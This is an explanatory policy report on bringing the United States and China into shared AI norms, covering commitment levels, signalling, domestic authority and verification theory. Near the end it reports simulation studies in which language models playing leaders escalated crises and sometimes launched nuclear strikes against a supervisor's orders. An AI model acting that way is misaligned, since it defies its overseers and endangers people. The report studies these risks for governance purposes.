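# Bringing states with large AI programmes into shared international norms

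## What it means to bring a state into a shared norm

International norms are shared standards of proper conduct for states. Some are written and others rest on habit, and only some are legally binding. Examples include the rule against poisoning enemy soldiers and the expectation that a human will make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments, companies and researchers now want norms for artificial intelligence (AI), for instance on how developers test powerful systems or what armies may delegate to machines. Such norms would mean little without the United States and China, which build nearly all of the most powerful systems and regard each other as their main rival. Arms control negotiators have long faced the question of how rivals come to share a rule and what makes them keep it, and AI raises further questions.

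Norms take several forms. A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it, usually in two steps: a government signs to announce its intention and later ratifies to make the obligation binding. Customary international law develops from what states do over many years. A declaration is a public statement of what governments intend or believe, normally without legal force. An institution is a standing body with members and procedures, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. States also sometimes restrain themselves together without a written agreement, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, includes these tacit agreements among the ways arms control can work. The survey counts arms control as successful only when it restrains what states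 develop, build, deploy or use, so a signature alone is not enough.

### Signing, complying, changing, believing

Bringing a state into a norm can mean any of four things, and disagreements over whether it has worked often come from confusing them.

Signing is the most visible part of joining a norm, but a state can sign and accept little beyond the text. Governments did this early in the twentieth century when they agreed to limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing. CNAS recounts that they held back at first when war came, but commanders found it hard to operate submarines and aircraft within the limits, and the restraint did not last.

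A state complies with a rule when its conduct matches the rule, whatever the reason. States have kept the ban on permanently blinding lasers very well. Their armies gave up little, since they may still use "dazzlers", which blind soldiers for a moment and give much the same advantage on the battlefield. Many successful bans concern weapons that were not especially effective. A state that never much wanted a weapon can easily sign a ban and keep it, so compliance can be high even when the rule has no effect. Researchers call the error of crediting the rule in such cases a selection effect, and those who study treaty effects put much of their effort into removing it.

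It is harder to show that a state changed its conduct because of the rule. Police forces regularly use expanding bullets, which suggests that the bullets are useful, yet many states renounce them in war. CNAS traces this to the Hague Declaration of 1899, which is binding despite its name. Police use gives a rough idea of what armies would have done without the rule, and few other cases offer such a convenient comparison. Conduct can also change without a rule. Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers they caught with one.

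Finally, a state may come to believe that the rule is right. Prohibitions on poison go back to ancient times and are found across regions and cultures, though CNAS finds it unclear why death by poison should be worse than many other deaths in war. A government that has absorbed such a taboo does not reconsider each time whether following it is in its interest. Even here, motives are mixed. Armies have mostly refrained from using chemical weapons, the modern successors to poison, partly because of the suffering they cause and partly for fear that the enemy would retaliate in kind. As long as that fear lasts, outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

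A rival government mostly needs a state to change its conduct, and can accept cynical motives for the change. It cares whether the state believes in the norm because a state that does would still follow it where nobody can check.

### How a frontier model is made, and what outsiders can see of it

A state has a large AI programme if its companies or agencies can train models at or near the frontier, meaning models about as capable as the best in existence. Such a model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, perhaps a trillion of them. During training, the model processes text and predicts each next fragment of a word, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. The largest training runs of recent years used tens of trillions of fragments and took more than 100 days, according to Stanford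 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey. Further training on worked examples and graded tasks enables the model to answer questions or carry out work. All this calculation needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the field, "compute" means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform.

Compute is the part of an AI programme that another government can see. Code, training data and trained parameters are computer files, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even how many parameters their largest models have. Chips are physical objects, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips. The data centres that house them need power and cooling equipment large enough to see from above.

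Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia from satellite images and public sources in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the method, which estimates electrical power from the cooling equipment, then estimates the number of chips from the power, company statements and what is known of Huawei's processors. The result is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the capacity of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

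Several scholars have therefore proposed governing AI through its chips, much as governments control the uranium and plutonium that a bomb requires. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Critics of the analogy reply that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it.

Outside observation has limits. A satellite image of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are calculating. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training Grok 4, a 2025 American model, "speculative", though it is confident in its estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Smuggling also makes chips harder to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates, puts the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into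 China through 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

### Which states have large programmes

Two states qualify in late 2026, and they are far from equal.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% |
| Share of the computing performance of AI clusters (Epoch AI, May 2025) | about 75% | 15% |
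| Notable new models in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 |
| Position of the best public models, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | at the frontier throughout | seven months behind on average |

People most often quote the 75 to 15 split. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's new scientific panel on AI used it in July 2026, but it matches estimates that were already more than a year old. The 72 and 10 figures are newer and count all AI chips, not only those in large clusters. China's own production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

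China's models are much closer in quality to American ones than its stock of chips would suggest. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at up to nine months in late November. These comparisons use public releases, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for some time. It also cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. On the same estimate, Chinese developers recover half of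 that lead by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones.

No other state comes close to the leading two. South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, and Britain, France and Canada produced one each. The count includes any model that Epoch AI's staff judge noteworthy, so a state can appear in it without having a model at the frontier.

Companies do most of the work in large AI programmes, though the word "programme" can suggest a government project. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. A government that accepts a rule on AI development is therefore promising that companies will follow it, and some of those companies are richer than most states.

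### A ladder of commitment

Commitments between states fall into five levels, from least to most demanding: talks, declarations, notification, verified limits and joint institutions.

A government that only takes part in talks gives up nothing but time. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and attending committed them to no particular conduct. A government that endorses a declaration gives up a little more, because critics can later hold the published words against it. Tanner and colleagues describe a declaration from June 2026 in which the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a pro-growth approach to AI. A government that accepts a notification rule agrees to tell others about certain events, such as a serious accident, and so gives up information it might prefer to keep to itself.

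Under a verified limit, a government accepts a ceiling on what it may build or do, and the other parties have some way to check that it complies. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 are examples; both held for years and have since ended. CNAS points out that checking need not involve formal inspections, since the other parties' own intelligence services can sometimes see enough.

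At the top level, states hand part of their power over the technology to a common body. The United States proposed this for nuclear energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whose account Hatz reviews, conclude that it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states down. On this reading, a large lead on one side, such as the American lead in chips, is an obstacle to reaching the top level.

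An international body's name does not determine how much it commits its members to. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Membership on those terms would commit a state to less than a working notification rule does.

Washington and Beijing are on the lower half of the ladder. In 2024 they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Instead, each government issued its own statement. The two texts, printed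 together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff 2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement. The two governments were still developing the alert channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That month Trump and Xi met again, in China, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military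 decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Neither government has accepted a limit on developing AI that the other could verify.

### Moderation or cover

One school of thought expects that climbing further would change what either state does, because engagement moderates states. Officials who meet regularly learn what the other side fears, ministries take on staff to keep the agreement going, and a public breach becomes more awkward with each year of membership. CNAS offers some historical support. The 1997 ban on landmines probably contributed to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and the Cold War treaties on strategic weapons likely made later ones easier to reach. This evidence is suggestive at best, since rivals whose relations are improving for other reasons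 will also sign more treaties.

The opposite expectation is that engagement gives states cover. A government joins, takes the credit, points to its membership when criticised, and carries on as before while more scrupulous rivals hold back. The arrangement of September 2026 easily fits this reading. War on the Rocks quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and notes that Beijing's current five-year plan makes technological leadership a national goal, with AI at its centre. The suspicion is mutual, and an official in Beijing can distrust an American proposal for limits much as Moscow distrusted the Baruch Plan.

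The two expectations differ on what happens after a state joins. If engagement moderates the state, its conduct should gradually move towards the rule, even where no inspector visits, and its officials should begin to argue against leaving. If engagement provides cover, the state's budgets and training runs should continue as before while outside pressure falls away. US–China relations on AI do not yet show which expectation is right, because neither the dialogue nor the incident channel requires either government to give up anything it wanted to do. Both may also hold within a single state, if its foreign ministry takes an agreement seriously and its military does not.

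## Finding out what each government wants and who can commit it

Whether a state moves towards following a rule or uses it as cover depends partly on what its government wanted when it joined. Anyone proposing a rule should therefore find out what each government wants, and then whether its negotiators can deliver what they promise. Public statements, the obvious place to start, are weak evidence of what a government will do but a somewhat better guide to what it will refuse, since most leaders dislike reversing themselves in public.

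### China's declared position

Chinese officials have asked for international rules on AI for years, in similar terms. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements and traces Beijing's willingness to engage to 2017, when China published its national plan for developing AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on AI more capable than people. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". That October the Foreign Ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would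 bring on a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores, and offered to help write robust rules under the UN.

China's premier, Li Qiang, then proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, along with a 13-point action plan. The plan calls the UN the "main channel" for global rules, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). Xi Jinping promoted the organisation that autumn at the APEC summit, which Trump skipped, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

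Xi gave the fullest statement of Beijing's position in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He asked governments to "forestall loss of control" through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. He also asked his audience to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that Fortune (2026) linked to American-led restrictions on technology. Beijing is therefore publicly asking for people to stay in control of AI, for those restrictions to be lifted, and for the rules to come from the UN, where developing countries have votes.

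### The American position

American statements have changed with the president and, in the autumn of 2026, almost from week to week. Under President Biden the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a general commitment to safe AI that China also signed. Under President Trump it declined to sign the statement that 60 countries endorsed in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not safety (TVC News, *U.S. pushes for less AI regulation at Paris Summit*, 2025). A year later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

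Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the US administration objects to international bodies with authority over companies but is open to some kinds of cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the administration saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided how to do so.

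Trump's own remarks are harder to summarise. On 14 September, two days after the head of Anthropic had urged a slower pace of development, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Before Xi's visit later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, but Xi asked at the White House that AI development stay "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. In November he told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed regulation that would "stifle" AI, and after the summit he said of himself and Xi: "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes." He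 added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

Through all this the administration has held to two points. The United States must stay ahead, and no international body may regulate its companies.

### Establishing what was said

Even the wording of a statement can be uncertain, as with Trump's sentence in Shenzhen, which was reported in two versions. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "any form of robust regulation". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international bodies but leaving room for a bargain between Washington and Beijing. If he said "robust", he was ruling out strong rules from any source. A negotiator should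 check the recording before drafting anything.

Xi's Shanghai speech shows how quotation can mislead. MIRI quotes the passage on monitoring and human control but stops just before the sentence on national security. The July edition of MIRI's memo also introduced the quotation as a warning by Xi that AI "could escape human control". The October edition leaves out that interpretation, rightly, because the meaning of "loss of control" is in dispute. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically and thinks it probably refers to misbehaving systems. But "controllable", the older term in Chinese policy, can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before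 the speech used the term human control broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power.

The two governments' accounts of the November meeting also differ. Bessent announced an agreement on military decisions, but the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Similar differences ended several of their informal deals in 2025, because the two governments "couldn't agree on what they had agreed upon", according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025).

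### The dispute over Chinese sincerity

MIRI reads the Chinese statements as evidence of a real wish to coordinate. In support of this reading, the statements have been consistent over several years, some come from China's top leadership, and they also appear in documents for domestic use. In September 2026, for example, TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote that AI was showing a "self-accelerating trend" and listed deception and disobedience among the risks. But MIRI chose the quotations to make a case, and its list mixes leaders who can commit China with scientists who cannot.

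Other analysts see China's AI diplomacy as a bid for influence. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, point out that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025. If other countries adopted rules modelled on China's, Chinese products would already comply, while American companies would have to build a separate version, suppress content or leave the market. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO to agree positions with friendly governments and then take them to the UN, though he adds that developing countries have not endorsed China's programme in full.

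A narrower suspicion is that Beijing wants relief from export controls on chips. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) concedes that critics may be right that China will use talks as "performative cover" for complaints about those controls. Xi raised the two subjects together in Shanghai. But on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened the controls again, he still urged Trump to cooperate on AI risks, so Beijing has not made talks conditional on relief.

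The critics were writing in May and June 2026, before Xi's speech and TC260's warning. This newer evidence strengthens MIRI's case somewhat but doesn't settle the matter. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another of DigiChina's specialists, thinks Chinese leaders take safety more seriously now that their models approach the frontier, and have also realised that a would-be global leader must engage with foreign concerns. A government that wants influence and cheaper chips can also want AI to stay under control, and asking for something in return for accepting a rule doesn't prove indifference to it. A better test is whether Beijing would accept limits on its own developers that brought it neither influence nor chips, which no negotiation has yet publicly asked it to do. The two camps reach similar practical conclusions, since MIRI wants Washington to negotiate with China, and Wong and Fedasiuk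 want it to compete with China inside the same institutions.

An official in Beijing can be just as suspicious of American statements. In the speech that rejected global governance, Kratsios also launched programmes to finance and install American AI abroad, including a volunteer corps to help foreign public services use it. To that official, the refusal of global rules looks like part of a sales campaign. In the interview where Bessent announced the military understanding, he also said "We must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous.

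### Telling cheap talk from costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker could make it just as easily if it were false. A costly signal is an act that a government without the stated intention would be unwilling to take. An act can be expensive without being a costly signal. Xi's 5,000 training places cost money, but a government that cared only about influence would fund them just as readily, so they are no evidence of whether China is willing to restrain its own laboratories.

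Four questions help to sort one from the other.

1. **Who speaks?** A foreign ministry can publish a text that the army and the industry regulators ignore. A leader's speech is harder for them to ignore, although rank counts for less when the leader changes position often.
2. **Do technical officials attend?** A government that intends to operate a rule needs people who know how the systems work. Diplomats led the Chinese team at the Geneva talks of 2024, which ChinaFile's contributor counts against it.
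3. **Do domestic rules change?** New duties on a government's own companies cost it something whether or not foreigners are watching.
4. **What does the government give up?** It might be money, secrecy, a technical lead or a military option. The cost has to be one that this government minds paying.

The table applies the questions to two statements from each side.

| Statement | Speaker | Technical officials | Domestic rules | Given up |
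|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's support for an international AI institution, October 2023 | Foreign Ministry | Diplomats led the next talks | Binding rules, mainly on content | Little; China now hosts such a body |
| Xi on loss of control, July 2026 | Top leader | Standards committee followed in September | Modest duties for model developers | Nothing yet |
| Kratsios rejecting global governance, February 2026 | White House science director | He led the delegation | In line with the repeal of Biden's AI order | A say in international bodies |
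| Trump and Bessent on joint guardrails and military AI, November 2026 | President and Treasury Secretary | No public role | None changed | Nothing yet |

The American refusal comes closest to a signal backed by sacrifice, since the administration also withdrew from international bodies and declined to sign declarations. But an administration that places little value on those bodies loses little, in its own view, by leaving them. The refusal is probably sincere, and it leaves room for a two-country deal.

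The November statements do not yet bind either government. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or who would monitor compliance. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in American weapons systems, but Congress has passed neither. A published Pentagon order or a Chinese equivalent would be a stronger commitment than another summit remark.

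The policy to watch for signs of what Xi's speech meant is open release, the practice of letting anyone download a model. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, regards it as a rare chance for China to make foreign users dependent on its technology, and expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Giving up some of that advantage for safety would be a major sacrifice. But Arcesati warns that restrictions on foreign access could equally come from a fear of leaking know-how. A restriction would be a signal about safety only if it covered dangerous models at home as well as exports.

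### Who can commit China

In China the Communist Party's leadership makes decisions and the state carries them out. The legislature's standing committee formally ratifies treaties but does not overrule the leadership. Xi Jinping's agreement therefore matters most, and a ministry can commit China only as far as he has authorised it to. The army answers to a Party commission that Xi chairs, not to the Foreign Ministry, so a diplomatic text on military AI means little without some sign of that commission's consent.

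Once the leadership has decided, Beijing has ways to make companies comply. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register beforehand and to reflect "core socialist values". Wong and Fedasiuk describe a standard for training data under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source and must reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. The purpose is political control, and the rules contain little about dangerous capabilities, but they show that the Chinese government can intervene in how models are made when it chooses.

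Outsiders can sometimes anticipate new Chinese laws from drafts written by experts. An expert draft on personal data from 2019 contributed to the law China adopted in 2021. China has no comprehensive AI law, but ChinaFile describes three drafts by groups of legal scholars. Reversals are harder to foresee. China's leaders can't be voted out and replaced by a government that abandons their commitments, but no court or opposition party can hold them to those commitments.

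### Who can commit the United States

An American president can bypass the Senate with an executive agreement or an order, but the next president can cancel it. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down in 1999. China also signed in 1996 and has not ratified the treaty either.

US policy on AI testing has already changed with the presidency. Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024) reported that in January 2024 developers of models that posed national security risks began to give the Commerce Department safety test results before release, under a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later, on his first day in office. His administration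 partly reversed course in June 2026. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release and rules out any mandatory licence. A foreign government that had relied on the Biden rule would have lost it, and the Trump order provides no better guarantee.

The Super Intelligence Force has the same weakness. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so the important agencies are represented. The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacks authorisation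 from Congress.

A statute would last longer, because only Congress can repeal it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest and would let the government's testing centre, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow. A president who had promised China a limit on development would need powers of roughly this kind to keep the promise. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Democrats, who have proposed most of this legislation,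 take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass.

The companies are the remaining party, and they do not simply follow the government. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Anthropic's call for a slower pace, while the president dismissed it. A month later Anthropic was circulating its own draft federal law, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an accord with the White House. Their promises include an external safety auditor by the end of December and minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These commitments come from the companies that train the models and have deadlines, which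 is more than the summit statements offer. However, they are voluntary, and the administration they were made to leaves office in January 2029.

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September will be the first test of this machinery. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run it. The Super Intelligence Force's charter includes the question of whether American laboratories should have a legal duty to report hacking and security breaches to the government. Until Congress or the agencies impose one, an American official can tell Beijing only what the companies volunteer, what state laws make them disclose, or what the government finds out itself.

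## Choosing a rule that rival states can keep

Even when both governments can deliver what they promise, rivals find some rules much easier to keep than others. It helps if the rivals face a common danger, so that each gains when the other obeys, and if each gives up little by obeying compared with that gain. Each side must also be able to detect a breach, because a government that expects its rival to cheat in secret has a reason to cheat first.

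The ban on blinding lasers held and the early limits on submarine warfare collapsed largely because the laser ban required states to give up much less military advantage. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), illustrate the role of visibility with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, in which the great powers capped the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers without inspectors. Intelligence services could recognise a battleship in the shipyard by its heavy guns and armour, which no merchant ship had.

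Politics largely determines whether two states share a danger, but cost and visibility depend much more on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's work is the most systematic attempt to explain how technology affects them.

### Distinguishability and integration

Almost all technology is "dual use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Every modern arms control agreement limits something with a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why some negotiations fail. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties matter.

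Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions are made the same way, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and cheap technologies tend to spread furthest.

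If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, cheating is harder to detect, so the parties need closer inspection. But inspection is more dangerous when the technology is widely used, because inspectors see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn how the host builds all its drones, along with commercial trade secrets, whereas those at a nuclear power station learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control.

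### Testing the theory on modern weapons

To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, since the industrial revolution began around 1760. According to their appendix, they drew candidates from existing lists, including the US government's lists of critical technologies, and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, supporting technology and manufacturing methods, none of which can be a weapon by itself.

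That gave a list of 24 technologies. Five of them (rockets, spacecraft, drones, firearms and biological agents) changed character over time, so each counts as two episodes, for a total of 29. The researchers graded every episode high or low on both properties, then searched negotiating records and declassified documents for signs that governments had feared undetected cheating or the exposure of secrets.

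| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 episodes, agreements in both | 6 episodes, agreements in 3 |
| Many uses | 16 episodes, agreements in all, 3 of them forced on defeated powers | 5 episodes, 1 agreement, without verification |

Long-range missiles became easier to control as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence could find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and pads as the missile force. Washington therefore demanded inspections of both programmes, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open sites, while missiles sat in underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the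 two sides signed the SALT agreements on long-range missiles.

Space weapons became harder to ban as space technology developed. The superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, when satellites had few uses and intelligence agencies could usually identify them. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses both relied on satellites. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information disclosed in cooperative checks could create "an unacceptable risk".

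Vaynman and Volpe count 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate, five as neutral and none as contrary. This is a little too tidy, since they did the grading themselves and some of it looks arbitrary. They give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same grades on both properties, yet put chemical weapons among the technologies with few uses and biological weapons in the dead zone. States have a verified treaty on chemical weapons and an unverified one on biological weapons, so the placement fits the outcome better than it fits the grades. Politics also changed in the same years as rocket and satellite technology, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, a few disputed grades could not remove the contrast between 16 agreements in 16 episodes and one in five. Moving biological weapons into the same group as chemical weapons would leave the dead zone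 with no agreements.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The difference between a military AI system and a civilian one will usually be in the code, so an outsider would need access to the system's inner workings to find it. AI is also spreading into many military and civilian activities, and states will fear that even a limited inspection could reveal something about their other forces or products. They conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". In their appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers the same way on both counts. They also caution against reading much into the absence of treaties on these two technologies, since states had little to gain from restraining each other there.

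The speed of AI development adds to the difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may move on to a new generation before diplomats finish negotiating about the previous one.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology rather than whether they have it. Other governments can observe the effects of an attack without examining the system behind it. But they can respond only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback if they fear a catastrophe.

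Another way is to write rules that apply to military and civilian use alike. If a rule covers every very large training run, an observer needs to know only that a run took place and roughly how large it was, not what it was for. Secrecy remains a difficulty, because the data centres that train frontier models also do other work that their owners want to keep secret.

### Five candidate rules

The table compares five rules that governments could adopt between them, as things stood in early December 2026.

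| Rule | Danger both share | Cost of obeying | Could a rival see a breach? | State of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Nuclear war by machine error | Almost none | Hardly, because command systems are secret | US and China affirmed it in 2024, with no checks |
| Notice of AI incidents | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Embarrassment, some technical secrets | Only if the effects cross a border | US–China channel announced, details unsettled in mid-November |
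| Limits on autonomous weapons | Unintended escalation | A military advantage already in use | Rarely, because the difference may be in software | Experts have two years to draft an instrument |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | Panic over a rival's hidden progress | Secrecy about plans | Partly, because large runs need large sites | No agreement |
| Cap on frontier training | Loss of control over AI | The lead, or the chance to close it | Partly, but cheating would pay far more | No agreement |

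When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' accounts of the meeting included the point. There is some evidence that giving AI this decision would be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Simulations with models that are now out of date prove little about real command systems, but they give both governments a reason to be careful.

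The 2024 affirmation of human control covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to it. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its command networks relies on AI to sort incoming data, and one of its five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the system. A president who had a few minutes to act on a machine's summary of an incoming attack would still be in control under the literal wording of the affirmation.

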